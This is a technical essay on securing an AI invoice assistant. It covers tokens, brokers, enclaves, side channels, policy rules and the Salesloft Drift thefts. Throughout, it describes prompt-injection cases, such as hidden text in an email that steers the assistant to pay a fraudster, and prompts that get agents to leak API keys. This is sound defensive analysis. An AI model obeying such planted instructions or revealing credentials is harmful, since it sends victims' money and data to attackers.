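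Attackers can learn from network traffic without controlling the host. Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers described in November 2025, identifies the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the packets in a streamed answer. The researchers tested 28 models with a classifier trained to spot questions about money laundering. In a simulation with one such conversation among 10,000 others, the classifier found 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false positives for many of the models. Padding the packets, grouping tokens together and adding fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. An enclave doesn't prevent this attack, because the answer has to leave the enclave to reach the user.

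An observer can learn more from an agent's network traffic than from a chat's. The order and timing of the agent's connections both reveal information. For example, a connection to the bank shows when the company pays its bills. To disguise its traffic, the company can pad messages to a few standard sizes and make dummy lookups at random times. It can't make dummy payments, so the connection to the bank is harder to disguise unless the assistant collects payments and sends them once a day. Running the orchestrator and the model in one enclave also keeps their messages to each other off the network.

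### Restoring an agent's memory to an older state

The operator can also interfere with the assistant without reading anything. SEV-SNP's protection against replayed memory doesn't extend to the disk, so the operator can stop the assistant, replace its encrypted notes with last week's copy and start it again. The old notes decrypt correctly because the assistant wrote them with the same key. Attestation doesn't cover the notes.

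Suppose the assistant noted on Tuesday that it had paid the March invoice and that the employee had withdrawn approval for another supplier. If the operator then gives it Monday's notes instead, it may pay the invoice again and treat that supplier as approved. The operator could also start two assistants from the same notes, and each would find its own history consistent.

The usual remedy is a freshness counter, like the one that protects Omega's log. The counter can only increase, and it is kept where the operator can't reset it. Each time the assistant saves its notes, it raises the counter and stores the new value with them. On startup, it accepts the notes only if their stored value matches the counter.

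The order of these steps matters if the server crashes halfway. If the assistant raises the counter first and crashes before saving, its newest notes look outdated and it won't start. If it saves first, both the old and the new notes may pass for a short time. The counter must also be kept outside the operator's control, such as at a second company or on a group of enclaves in different places, and the assistant has to wait for a reply from there each time it saves.

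For payments, the company can get much of the benefit more cheaply by giving each invoice a unique reference and having the bank reject duplicates. The bank then has a record of the payment even if the assistant has lost its own. The employee's withdrawal of approval would still need a separate record outside the assistant.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both respond to the interposer attacks by saying that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of what they promised to protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no mitigations.

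There is a good case for drawing the line at physical attacks. Without an enclave, an administrator could copy the assistant's memory with a few commands, and so could a remote intruder who had taken over the hypervisor. An interposer attack requires someone to bring equipment into a guarded building, open a running customer's server and leave, probably with the knowledge of several colleagues. The enclave therefore stops most of the people who could otherwise read the invoice, and the rest are more likely to be caught.

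Current hardware does not support the broader promise, common in the marketing of confidential computing, that customers need not trust the operator at all. The promise fails against the cloud company as a whole, as opposed to its individual administrators and intruders, because a company that houses its own hardware can enter the building openly and spend as long as it likes on one of its servers.

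The vendors don't apply their own exclusion of physical attacks consistently either. AMD added its startup check for duplicate addresses in response to a physical attack. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD lists updates from December 2025 against another attack that requires physical access, while stating that the attack is outside its threat model. AMD seems to block physical attacks when a firmware update can do so. Deterministic encryption is built into the silicon, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change it.

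Governments may also seek data held in enclaves. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records, and the recipient may not disclose the demand. They don't order anyone to attach an interposer, so the number is weak evidence of how often a government could get at data in an enclave. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary is the wrong goal, and that the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". By that standard, an attack that takes $1,000 of equipment and 15 minutes is uncomfortably easy, although a cloud company would lose much more than the price of the equipment if its customers found out.

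### Known hardware and several roots of trust

If an attacker can forge a report with a key from any machine, a verifier can accept only particular machines. Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets the organisation that manages a server sign a certificate containing the processor's unique number. The verifier checks this number against the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a server the verifier doesn't accept fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a different processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

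Intel and AMD offer similar certificates for their own chips. AMD intends its version for cloud companies that have registered with it, whereas any owner of Intel servers should be able to use Intel's. The essay reports that Microsoft's Azure already signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in its data centres. Google Cloud did so only for a managed service that runs customers' containers. The Proof of Cloud project uses human witnesses to confirm where a server is. This method doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but it is slow because someone has to verify every processor.

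Sakurai assumes that no attacker can reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate therefore protects the invoice from an outsider who owns a server, but not from the cloud company, which signs the certificates. The list of known hardware also doesn't help if an intruder takes over the host software of a Milan server on it.

Requiring two roots of trust, as Apple does alongside its hardware ledger, helps only if both reports are about the same machine. In the attack on GPU attestation, the customer received one report under Intel's authority and another under NVIDIA's, and both passed although the GPU was in a different computer. Some designs tie the reports together with a TPM, a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's own vulnerabilities and cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. Half a second matters little when the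 assistant takes a minute to process an invoice, so the added vulnerabilities seem to be the stronger objection.

None of these measures changes how the processor encrypts its memory, so servers now in use will stay vulnerable to interposers until their owners replace them. A company that can't accept this risk could place its own servers in a building it controls and hire another firm to run the hypervisor. That firm would then control the software but have no physical access, which is the situation these chips were designed for.

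## Short-lived credentials and how agents pass authority on

Whether or not it runs in an enclave, the invoice assistant has to prove to the mail server, the supplier database and the payment service that it may use them. The easiest way is a static API key, a long random string that the developer copies into the assistant's settings. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, points out that such a key doesn't prove who is calling, because it works for anyone who has a copy, and that copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain functions, so the post is too sweeping when it describes API keys as unscoped, but a restriction chosen when the developer set up the assistant is unlikely to fit a single invoice.

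### What an access token contains

OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf, replaces the key with an access token. An authorization server, such as the company's sign-in service, issues it. Many tokens are short signed texts with named fields:

| Field | Meaning | In a token for finding the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| `act` | Who is using the token | The mail-reading sub-agent |
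| `sub` | For whom | The employee |
| `aud` | The audience, the one service that should accept it | The company's mail server |
| `scope` | Which actions it permits | Reading messages |
| `exp` | When it expires | Five minutes after issue |

The mail server checks the signature against the authorization server's public key, then compares the audience with its own address and the expiry time with its clock. If the sub-agent added permission to send mail, the signature would no longer match. If it presented the token to the payment service, the service would refuse it because the audience is wrong. An API key usually contains none of this information. The service stores the key's permissions separately, and they stay the same whoever uses the key and for whatever task.

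The mail server can check a signed token without contacting the authorization server, so it is hard to cancel a token before it expires. This is one reason to keep token lifetimes short.

### How a program proves which program it is

The authorization server should issue this token only to the real sub-agent. If the sub-agent proved its identity with a stored password, the company would have replaced one static secret with another. SPIFFE, a specification for identifying running programs, avoids the stored password. It gives each program, or workload, a name such as `spiffe://company.example/mail-reader` and a short-lived signed document that proves the name. SPIRE, which McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication*, describes as a production-ready implementation, works roughly as follows:

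1. When a server starts, a SPIRE helper program on it proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud company.
2. The sub-agent connects to the helper on the same machine and asks for its identity. It sends no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system which process has connected, and looks up facts such as the user account it runs under and the software image it started from.
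4. If these facts match an entry that an administrator registered earlier, the helper gives the process a private key and a certificate containing its SPIFFE name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it before it expires.

The evidence comes from the operating system, so an operator who controls the machine can falsify it unless the company also requires an enclave's attestation report. SPIFFE also identifies processes, so a sub-agent that runs as a second model loop inside the orchestrator's process gets the same name as the orchestrator. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to run them in separate processes.

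Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed a related problem, which is that OAuth distinguishes only loosely between a piece of software and one running instance of it. In the invoice example, an investigator would want to know which instance read the email, because only that instance had the planted text in its context window.

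The certificate proves that the caller is the mail reader, but SPIFFE leaves other systems to decide whether the mail reader may open this employee's mailbox.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

After the employee signs in, the orchestrator holds a token that covers the whole task. If it gave this token to the sub-agent, an attacker who planted an instruction in an email could use all of that authority. The OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, lets the orchestrator obtain a narrower token. The orchestrator sends the authorization server the employee's token, proof of the sub-agent's identity, and the audience and scope it wants. The server checks both identities, applies its own rules and issues a new token with the employee as the subject and the sub-agent as the actor. The orchestrator should make this request itself, because the sub-agent would need the broader token to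 make it.

If the sub-agent delegates further, the next token can nest one `act` field inside another to record the delegation chain. Under the standard, services should base their decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as for information only. A payment service that follows this rule can log that a request came through the mail reader, but shouldn't refuse the payment for that reason.

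The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower, either. The authorization server sets the token's rights, and a carelessly configured server could grant the same rights or greater ones.

WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, argues that OAuth works well for one delegation step but runs into problems when agent A starts agent B, which calls agent C. RFC 8693 has a format for such chains. The harder problem is that B and C may belong to other companies, whose authorization servers have no basis for accepting one another's tokens. NIST mentions a specification still in development, called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorization through a series of calls and help ensure that it narrows along the way.

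### Binding a token to a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means that anyone who has a copy can use it until it expires. DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, ties the token to a private key:

1. The orchestrator generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a signature that proves it holds the private one. The authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the token.
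3. For every call, the orchestrator signs a small proof that contains the type of request, the service's address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service accepts the call only if the signature is valid, the hash of the public key equals the one in the token, and the proof is recent and made for this token and address. It can also remember the identifiers and reject a proof it has already seen.

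Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature in the third step. But the proof doesn't cover the request body, so a compromised proxy that handles the orchestrator's decrypted traffic could change the amount of a payment without invalidating the proof. DPoP also doesn't protect against an attacker who can make the orchestrator sign, which is a reason to keep the key in a separate credential broker.

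### The invoice, token by token

Suppose the employee signs in and asks the assistant to pay a supplier's March invoice for £1,840. The company could issue these tokens, each of which names her as the subject:

| Token | Who uses it | Audience | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Orchestrator | The assistant itself | `invoices.process` | 60 minutes |
| Mail | Mail-reading sub-agent | Mail server | `mail.read`, for messages from this supplier | 5 minutes |
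| Database | Orchestrator | Supplier database | `account.match`, which returns only yes or no | 2 minutes |
| Payment | Orchestrator | Payment service | One payment of £1,840.00 to one account | 1 minute |

No outside service accepts the sign-in token, because its audience is the assistant. The orchestrator can only exchange it for one of the other tokens, and the authorization server's rules determine which exchanges `invoices.process` allows.

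A plain scope such as `payments.submit` has no room for an amount. Another OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), adds a structured field for such details, so the payment token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/orchestrator" },
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
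  "iat": 1775124000,
  "exp": 1775124060,
  "jti": "pay-8c41",
  "authorization_details": [ {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "actions": ["submit"],
    "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "1840.00" },
    "account": "20417733",
    "reference": "March invoice 2291"
  } ],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the orchestrator's public key" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and `iat` and `exp` give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970. The payment service compares the order with `authorization_details` and rejects it if the amount or account differs. It also records `jti`, the token's unique number, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice during the minute the token is valid. The last field contains the hash for DPoP.

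These details help only if the token contains the right values. An orchestrator that accepts the sub-agent's false report will request a token for the fraudster's account. The authorization server should therefore require the employee to approve the payment before it issues the token, on a screen that shows the amount and the account holder's name, taken from the supplier database rather than the email.

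### Acting as the employee or as the assistant

If the employee gives the assistant her password, or the authorization server issues a token that names her but not the assistant as the actor, the assistant acts as her. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation. With her password, the assistant can do everything she can. Even if it has only a limited token, the payment log shows only her name, so nobody can tell from the log whether she made a wrong payment herself. NIST criticises this practice both for shared passwords and for agents that run on a laptop under the user's own account. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the CISA guidance on agents describes a similar case in which a compromised agent approves payments and still looks legitimate in the audit log. The guidance recommends a distinct identity for every agent.

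The assistant could instead act as itself, with its own account and permissions. The log then records the assistant but not the person who asked. The assistant's permissions also have to cover every request any employee might make, so an intern could ask it to submit a payment that the intern isn't allowed to submit. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. Giving the assistant its own account suits work that no particular user requested, such as a nightly search for overdue invoices, as long as the account has few permissions.

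The tokens in the table name both the employee and the agent. The payment service can then limit the assistant to what all three sources allow:

allowed actions = employee's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ token's permissions

The intern's request fails because the intern's own rights don't include payments, and the log records which employee the orchestrator acted for. The service has to make this comparison itself, and an old payment system that reads only `sub` would treat the token as the employee's own.

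Naming the employee everywhere also reduces her privacy. Flanagan is concerned that identifiers exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link one person's activities, and notes that a service can often check authority without identifying who granted it. The supplier database, for instance, only has to verify that some authorised employee wants the comparison. The authorization server could give each service a different pseudonym for the employee and keep the list that connects them, which investigators could consult if a payment went wrong.

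### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The assistant may well reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision of the specification, makes authorization optional. Tool servers that support authorization over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Tools that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment, which in practice can mean a static API key.

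When the assistant calls a protected tool server on the web without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the assistant to an authorization server. The assistant opens a browser, the employee approves the access, and the assistant receives a token. The assistant must name the tool server when requesting both authorization and the token, and the tool server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

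A tool server also must not pass on the token it received. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Without this rule, a malicious tool server could collect its users' tokens and use them to access other services.

The rules on stolen tokens are looser. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens but don't have to, and the core rules use bearer tokens without requiring DPoP. But for apps that can't keep a secret, such as those on a user's device, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the app uses it.

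Permissions can also accumulate. Suppose one server offers both reading and paying invoices, and the assistant starts with a token for reading. When it tries to pay, the server's reply identifies the missing scope. The assistant should then request a new token that combines this scope with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. But the new token still allows payments after the invoice is paid, which is the opposite of narrowing permissions at each step. A cautious developer could discard the new token and return to the one for reading, or put payments on a separate server.

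Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several new requirements. If a response names the authorization server that sent it, the assistant must confirm that this is the one it contacted, so that a malicious server can't trick it into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. The assistant also must not reuse its client credentials with a different authorization server. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and finds no fundamentally new concept among them.

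### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A valid payment token doesn't show whether anyone compared the supplier's account number with the company's records. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, released Dogwood, a policy language for requiring checks like this one. It builds on Cedar, an earlier AWS language whose standard rules cover only the current request.

AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how the company's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, uses Dogwood. Tool calls go through a gateway, which refuses any call that no rule permits. The policy engine records the calls in a session, with their inputs and outputs, and checks this history before allowing the next one. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour. Rules can also count earlier actions, add up amounts or require that a condition has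 held since some event.

In simplified notation, a rule for the invoice assistant could be:

permit submit payment if, within the last 10 minutes, match account ran with the same account number ∧ returned "yes"

This rule would stop the false report "Bank details updated and confirmed", as would the signed statements that *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes. The gateway enforces the rule outside the model.

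The history covers only one session, and whoever calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts every count from zero, so a limit of one payment per session won't stop an assistant that opens a second session. The account rule fails more safely, because a new session has an empty history and the gateway refuses the payment until the comparison has run again. Rules that require an earlier action are therefore a better choice for developers than rules that only count actions.

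A count of payments includes the one under consideration, so a rule that permits a payment only when the count is zero blocks even the first. The assistant has to wait for the database's answer before requesting the payment, or the comparison won't be in the history yet. Conditions can cover at most the last 24 hours, so a manager's approval on Friday can't support a payment on Monday.

The gateway and its targets must be in the same AWS account and region for these rules to control them. AWS notes that its policies apply to tool traffic that goes through the gateway, so an assistant with its own password for the bank could bypass these rules.

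Dogwood's code is open, but InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS intends the published interpreter for testing, not for production. A company that wants to run it elsewhere has to build a reliable event log, with trusted timestamps and authenticated events. The log is also another readable copy of the invoice data, because a rule can compare account numbers only if the log contains them. InfoQ therefore mentions the need for a retention policy and for keeping each customer's history separate.

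### Standards, drafts and products

Much of the work specific to agents is still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to apply OAuth and the IETF's work on workload identity, known as WIMSE, to agents without defining a new protocol. An IETF working group has adopted the document, and its IETF page lists a successor under the WIMSE group's name. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (IETF, 2026), a July proposal from Alibaba, combines several OAuth extensions to cover multi-step delegation and evidence of the user's consent.

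Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that an audit has to link the user's intent to the resulting actions and treat authorization as something that changes during a task. For the invoice, the log would need to show when the assistant gained the right to pay and what led to that, as well as the payment itself.

IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one, and each version expires after at most six months. The paper includes the standard notice that people should cite Internet-Drafts only as work in progress.

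| Status | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Published IETF standards | OAuth 2.0, token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, DPoP |
| Open specifications from other projects | SPIFFE, Model Context Protocol |
| IETF drafts | OAuth 2.1 (on which the Model Context Protocol relies), WIMSE, Transaction Tokens, the agent proposals described above |
| Single-vendor product | Dogwood as enforced in AWS's AgentCore |

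NIST has not issued a standard for agent identity either. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in which it asked how agents differ from other software and how companies should identify them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

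The August post, which draws on those comments, argues that companies should build on existing identity standards. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and says that companies can already issue narrow tokens restricted to one audience. The argument is convincing for an assistant inside one company, but less so for long delegation chains, where the post itself relies on specifications still in development.

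NIST shares Maloyan and Namiot's concern that users may get used to approving every request. In the invoice design, the employee is asked only about the payment, and the mail and database tokens are issued automatically. This should make her more likely to read the one request she gets. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which moves from common mistakes to the design of the systems that manage agents' identities.

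The August post expresses less confidence about consumers. A shop or bank has little control over the agent a customer chooses, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if the agent has the customer's password. Work on agent credentials bound to a consumer's identity is at an early stage, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

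## Keeping credentials away from the model, and what short lifetimes do not prevent

Even a token that permits only one payment is at risk if it enters the context window, because an attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to repeat it. A credential broker is a separate service that holds credentials and adds them to approved calls, so the invoice assistant's model can request a payment without receiving the token. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

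### How a broker handles one call

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent runs its model loop, its tools and its credential service separately. Microsoft describes a tool call roughly as follows:

1. The agent decides that it needs a tool and sends a request to a sandbox, a small virtual machine separate from the model loop.
2. The sandbox starts a new process for this call.
3. An identity service, which runs outside both the model loop and the sandbox, issues a short-lived token to the tool process.
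4. The tool makes the call through a network proxy, which checks every outgoing connection.
5. The result goes back to the agent, and the sandbox ends the process. The token never enters the context window.

In the invoice task, the model would write the amount, the account and the name of the payment tool. The broker would add the payment token, and the model would see only that the bank had accepted the order.

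A broker can also check the request before it adds the credential. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that gives the agent a handle for one kind of call, valid only in the agent's own session. The broker compares each request's destination and structure with what it approved, then inserts the key. When prompts told agents to reveal a web service's API key, the key leaked in every trial where the agent held it and in none with CapSeal. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible beside a model call. The test provides no evidence that CapSeal reduces misuse, because even the agents without it never made a successful unauthorised call.

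### Is credential theft "structurally impossible"?

Microsoft says three properties make credential theft "structurally impossible": the identity service runs apart from the agent, each token covers a single tool call, and tool processes receive only explicitly declared environment variables.

Whether this is true depends on which component holds the token, and Microsoft's description is inconsistent. In the steps above, the identity service gives the token to the tool process. Elsewhere, Microsoft says that the proxy attaches the token and that tool code "never handles tokens directly". It also lists a deployment option that provides access to credentials through a mounted storage volume.

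The sandbox runs Python and shell commands that the model writes. If the tool process holds the token, a planted instruction could lead the model to write code that prints it, and the output would go into the context window. Tokens can also leak this way without an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, attributes 73.5% of the vulnerabilities in a sample of agent add-ons to debug output, which agent frameworks pass to the model. If the proxy attaches the token after the request has left the sandbox, the code never has the token and can't print it.

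Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, which their employer makes. Code running inside the vault's sandbox called GitHub without holding a credential, and GitHub accepted the call, so the vault must have added one on the way. The code then searched its environment variables and 12 common file locations for the credential, and sent requests to three public services that return whatever they receive. It found nothing, and all 16 probes gave the expected result. The researchers did not test redirects or a compromised destination, either of which might expose a token after it leaves the proxy.

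These results make a narrower version of Microsoft's claim plausible, namely that code in the sandbox can't read a credential that only the proxy attaches. An attacker who breaks into the identity service or the proxy could still take the credential, because it exists in both.

Azure SRE Agent has had serious flaws. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one from April, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker without an account obtain information over the network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) lists another from August, rated 9.9, in which a missing authorization check let an existing user gain higher privileges. Microsoft fixed the August flaw centrally, according to *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in Microsoft Azure* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC. Neither vulnerability record mentions stolen credentials, so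 these flaws don't directly refute Microsoft's claim. But they show that separating components is not enough if the connections between them fail to check who is calling, and "impossible" is too strong for a design that depends on those checks.

### The case for short lifetimes

Since a broker can still leak, it makes sense to issue tokens that soon become useless. Lens' *Security Whitepaper*, which describes a platform for running agents inside companies, gives a lifetime of 60 seconds for tokens that control Kubernetes clusters. The argument for such short lifetimes has four premises:

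1. Attackers will sometimes manage to copy a token.
2. The copy stops working when the token expires.
3. The attacker can't get a new token after that.
4. The damage grows with the time during which the attacker has a working token.

If all four are true, a shorter lifetime means less damage. A thief who is equally likely to copy the token at any moment of its lifetime L has, on average, L/2 left to use it. Shorter lifetimes also mean more work for the issuer, which handles N/L requests per second if N agents each renew one token every L seconds.

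| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 17 |

Short lifetimes help more if the thief needs time to find the token, for example in a log. If this delay D is shorter than the token's lifetime L, the average usable time is (L − D)² / 2L. A five-minute delay leaves about 25 minutes on average for a one-hour token and nothing for a one-minute token.

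Renewing tokens early reduces the benefit of a short lifetime. Azure SRE Agent replaces its one-hour storage tokens 15 minutes before they expire, so the token in use always has between 15 and 60 minutes left. A thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 37.5 minutes on average.

Seventeen requests a second is a light load for a sign-in service, but shorter token lifetimes make outages more disruptive. If the issuer fails for one minute, all 1,000 agents lose access with one-minute tokens, compared with about 17 with one-hour tokens.

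The fourth premise depends on what the token permits. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on revoking agents' access, calculates the number of unauthorised operations as the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten calls a second, that is up to 36,000 calls with a one-hour token and 600 with a one-minute token. The difference matters a lot if someone is copying a database one record at a time, but much less for the invoice assistant, because a single call can send the money to a fraudster.

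### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The third and fourth premises looked weak in August 2025, when attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let the agent work with those companies' other software, including Salesforce, where they kept customer records.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August. On 9 August, the attackers also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access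 and refresh tokens.

A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The true number probably lies between these figures, since not every victim makes an announcement. The attackers also stole tokens for services such as Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

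A timeline from Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, shows how quickly the attackers stole the data. They first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how it stored support cases. On 17 August, they exported the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

A one-hour token stolen at a random moment would still have enough time left for the export in 94% of cases, and a five-minute token in 33%. A one-minute token would always expire too soon if the export needed a valid token throughout. But the attackers had automated their work with a Python program, and smaller thefts take less time. A fraudulent payment that takes one second would succeed with 98% of stolen one-minute tokens.

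The attackers logged in repeatedly over five days, which suggests that they had either tokens that lasted for days or a way to get new ones. If they could get new ones, short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped them.

The support cases also contained credentials that customers had pasted into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the pasted credentials, so whoever stole them could have used them for further thefts long after 20 August.

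### When the thief can renew

An attacker who remains inside the orchestrator or the broker receives each new token, however short its lifetime. Key-bound tokens help only if the private key is stored where the attacker can't read it, such as in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key. Even then, the attacker can keep requesting signatures until the company removes the attacker's access. Key binding also requires every service to check a signature on each call, which an older payment system may not support.

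A stolen refresh token is worse than a stolen access token, because the thief can use it to obtain new access tokens from anywhere. One remedy is to replace the refresh token at each use and cancel the whole authorization if someone presents an old one. If the thief and the assistant have the same refresh token, whoever uses it second triggers the cancellation. This occasionally causes a false alarm. If the network drops the reply containing the new token, the assistant will present the old one, and the employee will have to sign in again.

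After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party integrations every week. A secret stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. This is a clear improvement on a secret that never changes, but it still leaves enough time for a three-minute export.

Long tasks can make longer token lifetimes tempting. If the assistant asks a supplier about an invoice and the answer takes three days, the developer may want to issue a token that lasts a week. The standards don't always prevent this. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), a comparison of four protocols, notes that A2A, which lets agents from different makers work together, sets no strict expiry even for sensitive operations.

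A better design pauses the task and requests a new token when the answer arrives. The broker then has to store a record of the employee's permission for three days, and this record can become as valuable to a thief as a refresh token. The broker can instead request her permission again before it issues a payment token, but this delays the payment until she is at her desk.

Automatic renewal avoids the wait but removes part of the protection. Azure SRE Agent renews its tokens for code-hosting services 20 minutes before they expire. A copied token still expires, but the agent can keep its access until someone withdraws it.

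### Misuse without theft

An attacker doesn't need a copy of the token if the agent will use it for them. If the white text in the email gets the assistant to pay a fraudster, the broker adds a valid token as usual. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity and delegation, explicitly states that its tokens cannot prevent this.

The broker still limits what the attacker gains. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, a compromised agent gives an attacker access to the broker's interface but not to the keys behind it, so the attacker can't take the keys and use them elsewhere later. However, an attacker who compromises the invoice assistant can still send money through the broker's interface.

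Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score risks with and without a broker, on a scale up to 25. With a broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't change what the service allows a valid token to do. The reduction to 15 seems right for an assistant whose payment token covers any amount, but too small for one whose tokens each cover a single approved payment.

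Asking the employee to approve each payment is the most direct remedy, but if she handles 200 invoices a day and spends 20 seconds checking each one, approvals take her more than an hour a day. A company could require approval only for large amounts and new accounts, but a fraudster who has taken over an existing supplier's account could then stay below the threshold.

Azure SRE Agent offers a similar choice. Its Review mode requires approval before any operation that changes something, while its Autonomous mode lets the agent use its own identity directly. If the agent lacks permission for an operation, the service can prompt the user to approve running it with the user's own credentials. This is convenient for legitimate operations, but if the agent is following a planted instruction, one careless approval lets the attacker exceed the agent's permissions.

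A daily spending limit works even when nobody reviews the payments. If the limit is £5,000, a manipulated assistant can lose at most that much in a day, but a genuine invoice for £6,000 has to wait for a person to approve it. The payment service or the broker should enforce the limit, because the model may ignore one that exists only in its instructions.

The company also has to decide what happens when the program that counts the spending is unavailable. Lens lets requests to the model continue. Its limit covers the cost of running the model, where a short overspend is probably better than stopping every agent. A payment limit should instead block payments until the counter is back, or an attacker could remove the limit by overloading the counter. The company may then pay suppliers late after an outage.

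The broker in *Caging the Agents* restricts how many requests an agent can send, how large they are and where they go. A cap on exported records would have slowed the theft from Cloudflare, but the company would need an exception for its own backups and reports, and an attacker would look for it.

### How far revocation reaches

Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. That was 12 days after the first known theft. A faster way to cancel tokens would have made little difference unless someone had also noticed the thefts sooner.

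Fast revocation also conflicts with letting each service check a signed token by itself. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for delegating authority between agents, describes several ways to handle this. A service can ask a central server about the token at every use, which adds a network request to each call. Tokens can instead last about five minutes, with the issuer refusing to renew revoked ones. A thief can then still use a revoked token for up to five minutes, and each renewal adds a delay. A service can also check every token in the delegation chain, which lets the company cancel one sub-agent's authority without affecting the rest, but longer chains take longer to check.

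The invoice assistant can combine these methods. The payment service should check with the central server before each payment, since a delay of a fraction of a second matters little there. The mail server can rely on expiry, because the assistant may read hundreds of messages and a few more minutes of access to one supplier's email is a smaller risk.

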